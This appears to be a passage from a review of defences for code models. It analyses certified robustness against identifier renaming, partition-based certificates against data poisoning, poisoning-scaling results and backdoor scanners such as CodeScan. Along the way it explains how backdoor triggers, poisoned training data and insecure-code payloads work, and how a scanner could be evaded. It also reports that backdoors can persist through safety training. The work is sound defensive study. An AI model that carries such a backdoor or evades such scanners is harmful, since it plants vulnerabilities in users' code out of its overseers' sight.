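
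### ENBECOME

In March 2026, Han and colleagues brought this idea to code models with ENBECOME, which they describe as the first certified defence for such models. (CodeDenoise, which Tian and colleagues also based on randomized smoothing, has no proof.) ENBECOME needs only the model's labels and no retraining:

1. Select 90% of the names in the function at random.
2. Insert, replace or delete random characters in each selected name, in the same way at every occurrence. For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`.
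3. Run the model on 100 such copies and output the majority label.
4. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ and an upper bound $\overline{p}$ on the vote share, each with an error probability of 0.001. Then raise $r$ from zero for as long as

$$\underline{p} - \Delta(r)\,\overline{p} > \tfrac12$$

Han and colleagues tested it on CodeBERT against the renaming attacks MHM and ALERT and against CODA, which also changes the program's structure. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for defect detection. RoPGen is an older defence that trains on varied coding styles.

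| Defence | Accuracy | MHM | ALERT | CODA | Average ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.86% | 36.12% | 46.80% | 44.39% | 42.43% |
| SPACE | 64.23% | 23.40% | 29.85% | 28.64% | 27.29% |
| RoPGen | 63.40% | 20.50% | 21.47% | 23.34% | 21.77% |
| ENBECOME | 62.15% | 8.80% | 8.74% | 11.70% | 9.74% |

According to the paper's abstract, ENBECOME lowers accuracy by 0.29%, but the results table shows a rise of 0.29 points, from 61.86% to 62.15%, so the abstract probably has the sign wrong. In clone detection, the average ASR fell from 21.51% to 1.33% with no change in accuracy.

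These results are good, but they come from tests and do not depend on the theorem. They also give little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who expects the vote and looks for names that still mislead the model when most other names are altered. In the experiments described earlier, strings optimised to work on many functions remained almost as effective against a vote over five renamed copies.

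ENBECOME also reduced the attack success rate of BadCode's name triggers, from 91.55% to 42.31% in defect detection and from over 96% to 9.30% in clone detection. A sound certificate would cover such triggers too, because changing `len` to `len_qv` is a renaming.

### Which renamings the proof covers

The proof requires the two copies to be identical whenever they keep none of the changed names. Replacing names with placeholders guarantees this, but editing their characters doesn't. If the attacker renames `nbits` to `mp3`, ENBECOME might turn the original into `nbQits` and the attacked version into `mp3x`. The copies still differ, and most of what the attacker wrote remains in the model's input.

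An older defence for text, from Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, shows how to measure the damage. SAFER swaps each word for a random one from a list of similar words, and bounds the change in the vote by how far the lists of the old and new words overlap. Applied to ENBECOME, if the attacker changes one name and a share $q$ of the random variants of the old and new names coincide, the vote can move by up to

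$$1 - 0.9\,q$$

With full replacement, $q$ is 1, which gives the 0.10 in the table above. If the edit instead replaces one random letter of a five-letter name, `nbits` has 125 variants, 24 of which are also variants of `nbitz`, so $q$ is 0.192 and the bound is 0.83. No vote is large enough to offset a bound that high, even though the attacker changed only one letter. For `nbits` and `mp3`, $q$ is close to zero.

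The theorem covers any renaming of up to $r$ names, whatever the new names are, but only for a method that replaces the selected names completely. If the edits replaced every character but kept the length, it would cover new names of the same length. For partial edits like those in the paper's examples, the theorem doesn't establish the stated radius for any renaming, though the predictions may well be as stable as Han and colleagues report.

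ENBECOME's formula has another problem, which full replacement would not fix. It multiplies $\Delta(r)$ by the vote share, and Levine and Feizi's formula doesn't. In the example with 20 names and a vote share of 0.75, it subtracts only $0.284 \times 0.75 = 0.213$ for three changed names. This leaves 0.537, which is still above 0.5, so the formula certifies three changes instead of two.

The multiplication is valid only if the model's label doesn't depend on whether a copy keeps one of the changed names. Suppose a model labels as "defective" all 54 pairs that include at least one of three particular names, and 89 of the other 136 pairs. The vote for "defective" is then 143 out of 190, or 0.753. An attacker who changes those three names can flip all 54 labels, which lowers the vote to 89 out of 190, or 0.468, and changes the majority. Defenders should expect this kind of dependence, because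 attackers look for the names a model relies on.

The extra factor comes from RanMASK, a text defence that was developed from Levine and Feizi's work and introduced in Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Their theorem is correct, because its factor is the vote share among only those copies that keep a changed word. But that share depends on which words the attacker changes, and an attacker doesn't choose them at random. Zeng and colleagues estimated the share for randomly chosen positions, found it almost equal to the overall vote share, and used the overall share from then on. The radii they report, at least five words for over half of a set of news texts and two for a set of film reviews, depend on this substitution.

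Two smaller issues also affect ENBECOME's figures. Han and colleagues use $k$ for both the number of names they alter and the number they leave unchanged, and only the second meaning gives a usable radius. Their algorithm also seems to return the first $r$ that fails the test, since the guarantee stated below it covers fewer than $r$ changes. If the code does the same, the reported radii are one too high.

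### What a radius of 1.63 is worth

Taken at face value, ENBECOME's average radius is 1.63 names for defect detection, where functions average 6.55 names, and 2.39 names for clone detection, where they average 8.20. The attack on `av_fft_init` at the start changed two names, more than the average radius for defect detection.

Functions with many names gain little. If each copy keeps 10% of the names, the share of copies with none of the $r$ changed names is roughly $0.9^r$. This share falls below one half at seven changes, however long the function is. The next table shows the largest radius the sound formula can give when all 100 copies agree.

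| Names in the function | Names kept | Largest radius | Share of names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% |

Renaming a variable costs an attacker almost nothing, so someone attacking a function with 50 names has little reason to stop at five.

Masking more names increases the radius but leaves the model less information for its prediction. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK has 96.2% accuracy and a median radius of one word when 40% of the words are masked, and 91.1% accuracy and a median radius of five words when 90% are masked.

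Hiding every name makes $\Delta(r)$ zero for any $r$. This is the normalization described in the previous section, which needs only one query and no statistics. Smoothing is worth the extra queries and statistics only if the few names left in each copy make the vote more accurate than a model trained on placeholders alone. Han and colleagues don't make this comparison, which should come before any further work on larger radii.

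Certified accuracy would also reveal weak models. On defect detection with ENBECOME, StarCoder had an average radius of 1.74 and CodeLlama 1.02, but their accuracies were 49.0% and 45.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

The repeated queries make ENBECOME slow. In defect detection it took 0.724 seconds per function, compared with 0.010 to 0.015 seconds for the models trained with RoPGen or SPACE. Han and colleagues count the time for making the copies separately, as preparation. This took 1,328 seconds for 1,000 functions and, unlike training, must be repeated for every new function. The total is therefore about two seconds per function, so SPACE, which took 2,240 seconds to train, takes less time overall after about 1,100 functions. A team that rents its model also pays for 100 queries per function instead of one.

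They chose 100 copies because more copies didn't lower the attack success rate further. But more copies would tighten the bounds and raise the radius, so a defender who wants certificates should choose the number based on the bounds and radius.

A sound version would be simple to build. It would replace the selected names with fixed placeholders, drop the extra factor, and fine-tune the model on code masked in the same way, as Levine and Feizi did with images. It could also need less computation for short functions. If a function has seven names and each copy keeps one, only seven different copies exist, and running all of them gives an exact certificate with no sampling error.

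### Inserted code

An inserted line such as `int k = 7;` remains after renaming, so the copies differ whichever names they keep. Changes other than renaming still affect current systems. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that six standard rewrites, including adding dead code and turning loops into recursion, lowered the average success rate of AI agents from 32.8% to 26.9%. Rewrites modelled on real development lowered it to 19.1%, although nobody had designed them to hide the vulnerability.

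RS-Del can certify against insertions because it deletes parts of the input at random. If it deletes each element with probability $p$ and the attacker has inserted $n$ elements, all of them disappear in a share $p^n$ of the copies. What remains in those copies has the same distribution as copies of the original. Huang and colleagues extend this to any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With two labels and a vote share of $\mu$, the certified radius is

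$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(\tfrac32 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

They tested it on a malware detector that reads raw bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended model, and the median radius was 137 bytes. That is 0.06% of a typical file in the test set, but it isn't negligible, because 83% of matches in a widely used set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

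In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the deletion rate with input length, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words before accuracy suffers. They also argue that certificates measuring distance between embeddings typically fail to cover even the smallest edits to the text itself. One such method is *Text-CRS*, which Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) present as covering substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion.

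Source code is much shorter than a malware file. The line `int k = 7;` has five tokens, and a radius of five requires deleting about 90% of the tokens, even if all 100 copies agree. The earlier function `copy_name` has 33 tokens, so the model would have to find the overflow from about three tokens in each copy.

Deleting whole statements might work better, much as RS-Del can treat a machine instruction as one unit. Defects are often local, so most copies of a defective function would lose the defect and look clean. RS-Del lets the defender compensate by lowering the share of votes needed for the label "defective". Suppose each copy of `copy_name` loses 80% of its statements, the detector flags a copy whenever the `strcpy` line survives, and the defender labels a function defective if more than 10% of its copies are flagged. For the original function, 20% of copies are flagged. After an attacker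 inserts three statements, at least $0.8^3 \times 20\% = 10.2\%$ are still flagged, so the function is still labelled defective.

The assumption about the detector is generous. If it also needs the `malloc` line, both lines survive in only 4% of copies, and the function is classified as clean even without an attack. The threshold also requires clean functions to trigger a false alarm in fewer than one copy in ten. An experiment on Devign would show how many defects a model can detect under these conditions.

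### Restructured loops

Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop may change a dozen tokens in different places, which is more than a token-based radius can cover. Here too, converting every loop to the same form gives a complete guarantee, provided that the parser recognises each variant. But no list of such rules can cover every equivalent rewrite, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing.

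*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021) presents a method that certifies a prediction against such a list of rules, which the user writes and which may include insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues note that the method is feasible only for small sets of rules and works only for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one element at a time. Nearly all the code models discussed here are transformers.

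Some certificates cover features extracted from a program rather than the program itself. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each file by 2,381 features, drop random groups of about 50, and take a vote over 50 copies. Their radius applies to changes in those features, but one edit to a program can alter many groups. They also drop only a fifth of the groups, which is far too few for Levine and Feizi's bound because a changed group would still be visible in four out of five copies.

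### Generated output

Voting works when a model chooses among a few labels, but code search returns a ranked list. The closest work, *RobustMask* (2025), applies random masking to models that rank text. Voting is even harder to apply to code generators because two correct programs for the same request rarely have identical text. 100 copies of a prompt could produce 100 different answers and no majority.

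Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, proposes comparing what the programs do. An observer, such as a test suite, sorts them into classes $E$ that behave alike, and the distance between two prompts $x$ and $x'$ is

$$d(x, x') = \tfrac12 \sum_{E} \left| P(E \mid x) - P(E \mid x') \right|$$

The result depends on what the observer records. In Priami's example, six small programs sort arrays, and the audit runs each one on 121 inputs. An observer that records only return values can't distinguish a program that sorts a copy from one that overwrites the original array, unless it also checks the original array. The probabilities were set by hand, so the example tests the mathematics and not a language model.

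For a real model, the defender would have to estimate the distance from samples. With five classes of behaviour, an error of at most 0.1 and 99.9% confidence, Priami's formula gives a requirement of about 12,400 generated programs per prompt. The estimate covers only the pairs of prompts that the defender tested. Sampling pairs can't certify a radius, because that would require a bound for every edit within range.

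Checking the output avoids the problem. Priami proves that every program a sound verifier accepts meets its specification, however the prompt affected the generator. This helps only if someone has written a specification that rules out the flaw.

### What a distance between programs would need

The size of a change depends heavily on the measure used. The table applies three measures to small edits. The last edit can make a loop run one step past the end of a buffer.

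| Measure | Rename `buf` in `copy_name` | Insert `int k = 7;` | Change `i < n` to `i <= n` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names changed | 1 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Token edits | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Semantics-preserving rewrites | 1 | 1 | Not covered |

Counting token edits ranks code changes in the wrong order for a defect detector, because a one-token edit can create a defect but counts as the smallest change. A certificate of radius 1 would force the detector to give the code the same label before and after an edit that creates a defect, so one of the labels would be wrong. Huang and colleagues make the same point about text with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word.

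Counting semantics-preserving rewrites fits the attacker's task much better. It excludes edits that change the right answer, and a renaming counts the same however often the name occurs. To certify predictions using this measure, a defender also needs a random procedure that can turn programs a few rewrites apart into the same code. The defender must be able to calculate how much the procedure's outputs overlap, and those outputs must retain enough code for the model to make a prediction. Replacing names with placeholders meets these requirements for renaming, and converting loops to a fixed form meets them for loop rewrites. For inserted code, deleting statements creates the overlap but may also remove the defect.

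A procedure that combined all three would have to bound their joint effect, because attackers can mix rewrites. Researchers could start with a few rules, such as renaming, switching between two loop forms and inserting a limited number of statements, and report certified accuracy for each rule alone and for all of them together.

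## Proving limits on the damage from poisoned data

A certificate against poisoning guarantees that a model's prediction would stay the same if an attacker added or removed up to $r$ training examples, whatever those examples contained. The usual way to get this guarantee is to train many models and use each example to train only one of them. This differs from a certificate against renaming, which covers changes to the code a model reads rather than to its training data.

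### One vote per shard

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set out the method:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on that example's content, and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ disjoint shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with a fixed order and random seed, so that the same shard always produces the same model.
3. Run all $k$ models on each new input and output the label with the most votes.

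A poisoned example lands in one shard, so it can corrupt only one model. At worst that model moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the certified radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 for "defective". If an attacker corrupts any 12 shards, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and the answer is still "defective". Corrupting a thirteenth could tie the vote at 25 to 25. The defender doesn't need clean data to use this result, because if the training set already contains up to 12 poisoned examples, removing them wouldn't change the answer either. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, since the new version may go to a different shard.

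The guarantee compares the poisoned models with clean ones on the same input, including the trigger. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, the guarantee stops backdoors only if the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison. That is probably true of `_qv`, but a natural trigger such as `filename` also works on clean models, so the certificate could guarantee a wrong answer.

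### Why a 1% poisoning rate is too much

Poisoning 1% of a 20,000-example dataset means poisoning 200 examples, an average of four for each of 50 shards. If hashing spreads them randomly, fewer than one shard is expected to stay clean. An attacker who can compute the hash needs only 13 examples, each aimed at a different shard, to exhaust the guarantee in the example above.

Using more shards means making each one smaller. If a share $p$ of the models votes for the winner and there are two labels, the radius is about $k(p - \tfrac12)$. To withstand a poisoning rate $\epsilon$ in a dataset of $N$ examples, the defender therefore needs

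$$\frac{N}{k} \le \frac{p - \tfrac12}{\epsilon}$$

The left side is the number of examples per shard. At a 1% poisoning rate, it can't exceed 50 even if the models are unanimous, and with a 38-to-12 split it can't exceed 26. At 2%, the rate at which *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 98.6%, the limit for unanimous models is 25. Collecting more data doesn't raise these limits, because $N$ doesn't appear on the right side.

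It does help against an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of examples. Against the 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 mentioned earlier, 41 shards would be enough if the models trained on them all made the same prediction. Each shard would have about 11,000 examples.

This limit may also apply to defences that don't use voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$ and stay accurate. The paper proves this only in several special cases. If it holds generally, better guarantees will require models that learn from fewer examples.

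Levine and Feizi's experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) show how much the task matters. The median radius is the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy | Median radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
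| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

Fifty images are enough to learn something about digits but not about photographs, so extra shards reduced both accuracy and the median radius on CIFAR-10. Defect detection is probably at least as hard as CIFAR-10, because detectors trained on all of Devign are right only a little over 60% of the time. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models, but doesn't remove the basic trade-off.

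The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use its shard only for the labels. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0% and the median radius was 392 label changes. This version wouldn't cover the `_qv` attack, where the attacker also writes the code, but it suggests that small shards can work when the models share features the attacker couldn't influence.

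### TextGuard splits each text

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words instead of the examples. It hashes each word to one of $m$ groups, so a given word goes to the same group wherever it occurs. Every training text becomes $m$ shorter texts, each with the original label, and TextGuard trains a separate model on each group. Within a group, it sorts the words into a fixed order so that an attacker can't hide a trigger in the word order.

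A two-word trigger can affect at most two models, however many examples the attacker poisons. With $m$ models, the guarantee covers at most $(m-1)/2$ trigger words. Pei and colleagues used between three and nine groups. They measured certified accuracy only on texts outside the attacker's target class. At a 10% poisoning rate with a one-word trigger, it was 36% for film-review sentiment, 60% for toxic language and 75% for news topics, compared with zero on all three for partitioning by example.

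Longer triggers quickly weaken the guarantee. For toxic language with seven groups, certified accuracy fell from 76% with no trigger to 56% with one trigger word, 32% with two and 12% with three. The false labels also remain in the data, and when the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 30%, accuracy without any trigger dropped to 39%.

TextGuard's best results against attacks come from a variant that its proof does not cover, because each model receives the whole input at test time, including any trigger. In one test on film reviews, this variant reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 17.5%, while every other defence left it above 90%.

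### Would this work for identifiers or syntax?

TextGuard would discard too much information if it were applied directly to code. To detect the overflow in `copy_name`, a model has to use the fact that `strcpy` writes into a buffer whose size came from `len`. After hashing and sorting, those words could be in three different groups, and no model would have the information needed to connect them. Pei and colleagues expect the same difficulty with question answering. News articles can still be classified by topic after hashing and sorting because single words indicate the topic.

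The guarantee also depends on what counts as a "word". If TextGuard hashes whole identifiers, `len_qv` and `buf_qv` are different words and the trigger spreads over many groups. Hashing the parts of each name would keep `qv` in one group. An inserted line such as `int k = 7;` is harder to contain because it has five distinct tokens, so guaranteeing protection against it takes at least 11 groups. Attacks like AFRAIDOOR adapt the names to each input, so there may be no small set of trigger words to bound.

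A version designed for code could keep the syntax and hide only names. Each model would see the whole function, but only the name parts in its own group, with numbered placeholders for the rest. For the second name in `copy_name`, the models would see the following:

| Model's group contains | Original `len` | Attacked `len_qv` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `len` | `len_2` | `len_2` |
| `qv` | `var_2` | `qv_2` |
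| Neither | `var_2` | `var_2` |

Adding one name part changes only one model's input, so seven unanimous models would withstand three added parts. Every model's input would still show that `strcpy` follows `malloc`. The guarantee wouldn't cover triggers that replace whole names, because the original names they remove differ between poisoned functions and could affect every group's training data.

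The same idea could work for style if each model read code in which every style feature outside its group was standardised. A trigger based on loop form would then reach only one model. This defence would cover only the features on the defender's list, and dead code would need separate treatment. As a first experiment, researchers could train seven CodeBERT detectors on Devign with `_qv`-like triggers and compare their certified accuracy with that of a single detector trained only on code with placeholder names. The single detector would ignore such triggers without any vote.

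### Certificates for generated text

Voting is harder when models write text, because each token affects the ones after it and there are too many possible outputs to treat each one as a label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) keeps the shards and defines two guarantees. Stability means that no poisoning within the budget can change any of the first $L$ tokens. Validity means that such poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output, though it may change the answer in other ways.

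For validity, their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many models an attacker must win over before the harmful token has the most votes. (The printed formula gives the number of votes at which the harmful token catches up. If 20 models split 12 to 8, that number is 10, although the attacker needs to flip only three models. The two figures agree when the harmful token starts with no votes.)

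Their largest test was on choosing software tools for an AI agent. They split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, on each. The median radius was 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum for 500 models. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. They don't compare this with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by sharding. The task is also closer to classification than to writing a program.

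Results for free text were more modest. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models with one to four billion parameters on human preferences about chatbot answers, using 20 shards. The best method certified about the first eight tokens (roughly the length of `char *buf = malloc(len);`) against one changed example, and about one token against nine changed examples.

Validity lasted longer, for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 against nine. The paper's introduction gives over 90% validity and more than 20 tokens at nine changes, but those figures come from a collective certificate. A collective certificate limits how many prompts in a batch one attacker can affect at once, so it doesn't protect any particular prompt. When prompts were certified individually, only 26% to 55% had a certified first token at nine changes.

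Validity is also difficult to establish for code because ruling out one particular `strcpy` call doesn't rule out the same overflow written with `sprintf` or a loop. The defender would have to list every version of the overflow.

The vote also weakened a practical attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers. In the worst case, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. But each of the 20 voting models trained for 250 steps, while the undefended model trained for 5,000. Since backdoors can form later than ordinary behaviour, some of the benefit may come from shorter training. A single model trained for 250 steps would be a useful control.

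### Smoothing a model that is already poisoned

All of these methods require control over training. Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing (ICLR 2025), which Ghitu and Wicker credit to He and colleagues, starts from a language model that may already contain a backdoor. It adds randomness to the model's parameters in two phases and to the input text. It uses a tree search to look for the parts of the text where small edits are most likely to change the prediction, and concentrates the random edits there. The certificate covers triggers within a limited number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring units.

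The defender needs the model's weights but not the poisoned data, so a team that rents a model without access to its weights can't use the method. The smoothed model must also give the right answer by a clear margin when the trigger is absent, or there is no useful prediction to certify. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) also uses smoothing to certify text classifiers against backdoors.

The main problem for code is the assumption that triggers are small. Adding `_qv` to `len` in `copy_name` takes six character insertions, because the name occurs twice, and in a longer function it could take dozens. A style trigger may change even more. Random edits to the text can also produce code that no longer parses.

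### What stands in the way for code

Four searches of a large preprint archive found no poisoning certificate demonstrated on code models, though they could have missed work published elsewhere or described in different terms. The closest result is a certificate from Han and colleagues, which covers renamed inputs but not training data. The backdoor defences tested in *Securing Code Understanding* have no proofs.

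Duplication would weaken a certificate for a model trained on public code. Developers copy files between repositories, so one planted file can become 30 training examples. Exact copies have the same hash and go to the same shard, but a copy with a changed comment or variable name goes to a different one. To keep these copies together, the defender could hash a normalised version of each function, with comments removed and names replaced. Grouping files by similarity is riskier because an attacker could add a file that resembles two groups and merges them, which would move clean examples between shards and break the proof.

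Hashing the account that contributed the code might be even better. If all 210 `_qv` functions came from one account, they would go into one shard, and the certificate would be measured in accounts instead of functions. But attackers can open more accounts, and the method requires the dataset to record where copied code originally came from.

Pre-training is a more serious gap. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all start from the same base model, so a backdoor in that base could corrupt every vote. Splitting the pre-training data as well would mean pre-training hundreds of models, each on a small part of the corpus. Using several base models from different suppliers would be cheaper. If five bases each served ten of the 50 shards, one poisoned base could turn a 38-to-12 vote into 28 to 22 at worst, and the majority could still withstand two poisoned examples. The argument fails if the suppliers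 all trained on the same poisoned files.

Most of the computation goes into running the models. Training 500 models on 100 examples each took Ghitu and Wicker under two hours on one GPU, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when the models ran one after another. Adapting only the last three layers made answering about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54%. The computation is more manageable for small classifiers, since 50 copies of CodeBERT together have about as many parameters as one 6-billion-parameter model.

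It is not yet known whether small shards can support a useful defect detector, but a defender could test this before building anything elaborate. The defender could fine-tune CodeBERT on random sets of 50, 400 and 2,000 Devign functions, several times at each size, and measure how accurate the models are and how often they agree. Those two measurements are enough to estimate the certified accuracy at each poisoning rate. Because the bound on shard size requires models that can learn from few examples, the defender could also repeat the runs with a newer pre-trained model to see whether it needs fewer.

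## Defending models that write code

Researchers tested most of these defences on small classifiers, but the models that programmers use every day write whole functions and programs. Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that finds all students with a given major. The model could write either of these lines:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = '" + major + "'")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = %s", (major,))
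```

Both lines return the right students for "History", but the first also lets a visitor run SQL on the database by typing it into the search box, a flaw called SQL injection. An attacker who poisons the model only needs to make it more likely to write the first line.

### What changes when the output is a program

Someone attacking a classifier wants either a particular label or any wrong one. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) points out that these two goals don't cover models that generate text. It adds what it calls meta-tasks, in which the output has to satisfy some condition, such as containing an SQL injection flaw. Countless different programs satisfy that condition, so the attack success rate (ASR) is only as reliable as the tool or person that decides whether a program has the flaw.

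Trigger inversion can't try every possible output, and voting over altered prompts rarely produces a majority. Some attacks on code generators don't use a trigger. The poisoned model inserts a flaw whenever someone asks for a certain kind of code, so searching for a trigger won't detect these attacks.

Users of a commercial assistant usually can't see its training data or weights, so only whoever trains the model can use DeCE and the certificates against poisoning.

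### Poisoning doesn't get harder as models grow

Large models train on far more clean data than small ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra data dilutes the poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or twice that number. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

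At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With $n$ examples in total and $b$ of them poisoned, the results roughly fit

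$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 for an ASR of 50%, and about 20 out of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same data, so extrapolating from this one is risky.

If an attack needs only a constant number of poisoned documents, filtering them out gets harder as datasets grow. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which would be 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag 260,000 of them, compared with at most 250 poisoned ones.

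The result may not apply to insecure code. Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier work found harder to plant than backdoors that produce gibberish.

The backdoors may also not survive the training that follows pre-training. In one test, Souly and colleagues took models that answered in German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the ASR to below 30%. For Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. The new examples didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the opposite of the backdoor's behaviour, so whoever wrote them had to know what the backdoor did.

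A defender could try the same with code by fine-tuning a suspect model on examples of secure code, such as secure database queries and encryption. This may not remove the backdoor, because *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors, including one that inserted vulnerable code, could persist through safety training, especially in larger models.

### Do large models still depend on names and style?

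*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) tests how well nine models predict the output of short Python programs, before and after the programs are rewritten without changing their behaviour. A later revision includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025. For four of the models, the table shows the share of 479 contest programs whose output each predicted correctly. "Unrolled" means the last one or two passes through a loop were moved out of it.

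| Model | Original | Variables renamed | Loop unrolled | Unrolled as share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemCoder (7B) | 48.0% | 62.4% | 15.2% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6% | 76.6% | 18.4% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 29.0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 68.1% | 29.6% | 30% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with scores dropping by up to 70 points. But the largest drops may be an artefact. All nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score after loop unrolling, despite having very different abilities. This would happen if the tool could unroll loops in only about 30% of the programs and the table counted the rest as failures. The same problem could affect the results for rewritten loops and swapped `if` branches.

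Renaming is a better test because it applies to nearly every program, as GPT-5.2's score of 98.5% confirms. The smaller models probably improved because each program had up to two renamed versions, which gave them a second chance. GPT-5.2's score barely changed, but Gemini 3's fell by 32 points. Missing programs can't explain that drop, but timeouts or another technical problem might, so the result needs repeating.

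The evidence suggests that at least one large model can ignore names almost completely when it traces a program. But the new names were random, whereas an attacker would search for names that mislead the model. Predicting a program's output is also a different task from judging whether it is secure. Natural backdoors remain largely unstudied in models this large.

### Scanning a code generator

BAIT, a backdoor scanner for general language models, appends each vocabulary token to a set of ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. If the token begins the attacker's planted output, a backdoored model tends to complete that output whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore looks for continuations that are nearly identical across prompts.

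On code, this test can miss a planted flaw because the same flaw can appear with different file names and variables, so the continuations don't match word for word. It can also flag harmless code, which is often repetitive. For example, a prompt ending in `month` tends to produce a list of the months. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports that BAIT recovered the planted output in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when it was given the first token.

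The paper's own scanner, CodeScan, works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a type of vulnerability and collects ordinary prompts for tasks where it could occur.
2. CodeScan appends each candidate token to the prompts and collects the model's continuations.
3. It parses the continuations into syntax trees, normalises superficial differences, and looks for structures that recur across prompts.
4. A language model judges whether a recurring structure contains the vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the model as poisoned.

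CodeScan needs only query access to the model. Its developers tested it on 117 models, including CodeLlama-34B, with four attacks and three types of vulnerability. CodeScan averaged an F1 score of about 0.98 and ran 5.5 times faster than the most effective alternative.

CodeScan's main limitation is that it finds only the types of vulnerability on the defender's list. It also relies on the planted output appearing without its trigger, which an attacker who knows about the scanner could try to prevent. It can't distinguish a planted flaw from an insecure pattern the model learned from public code, though a company deciding whether to use the model may not care about the difference.

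### Semantic Consensus Decoding

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (SCD) tries to suppress a backdoor's effect while the model writes code, rather than detect the backdoor. The researchers designed it for Verilog, a language that describes computer chips, whose flaws can't be patched after manufacture. They assume that attackers hide triggers in words that don't affect what the chip does. In a request for "a security 8-bit synchronous counter", the trigger might be "security", while "8-bit", "synchronous" and "counter" are functional requirements.

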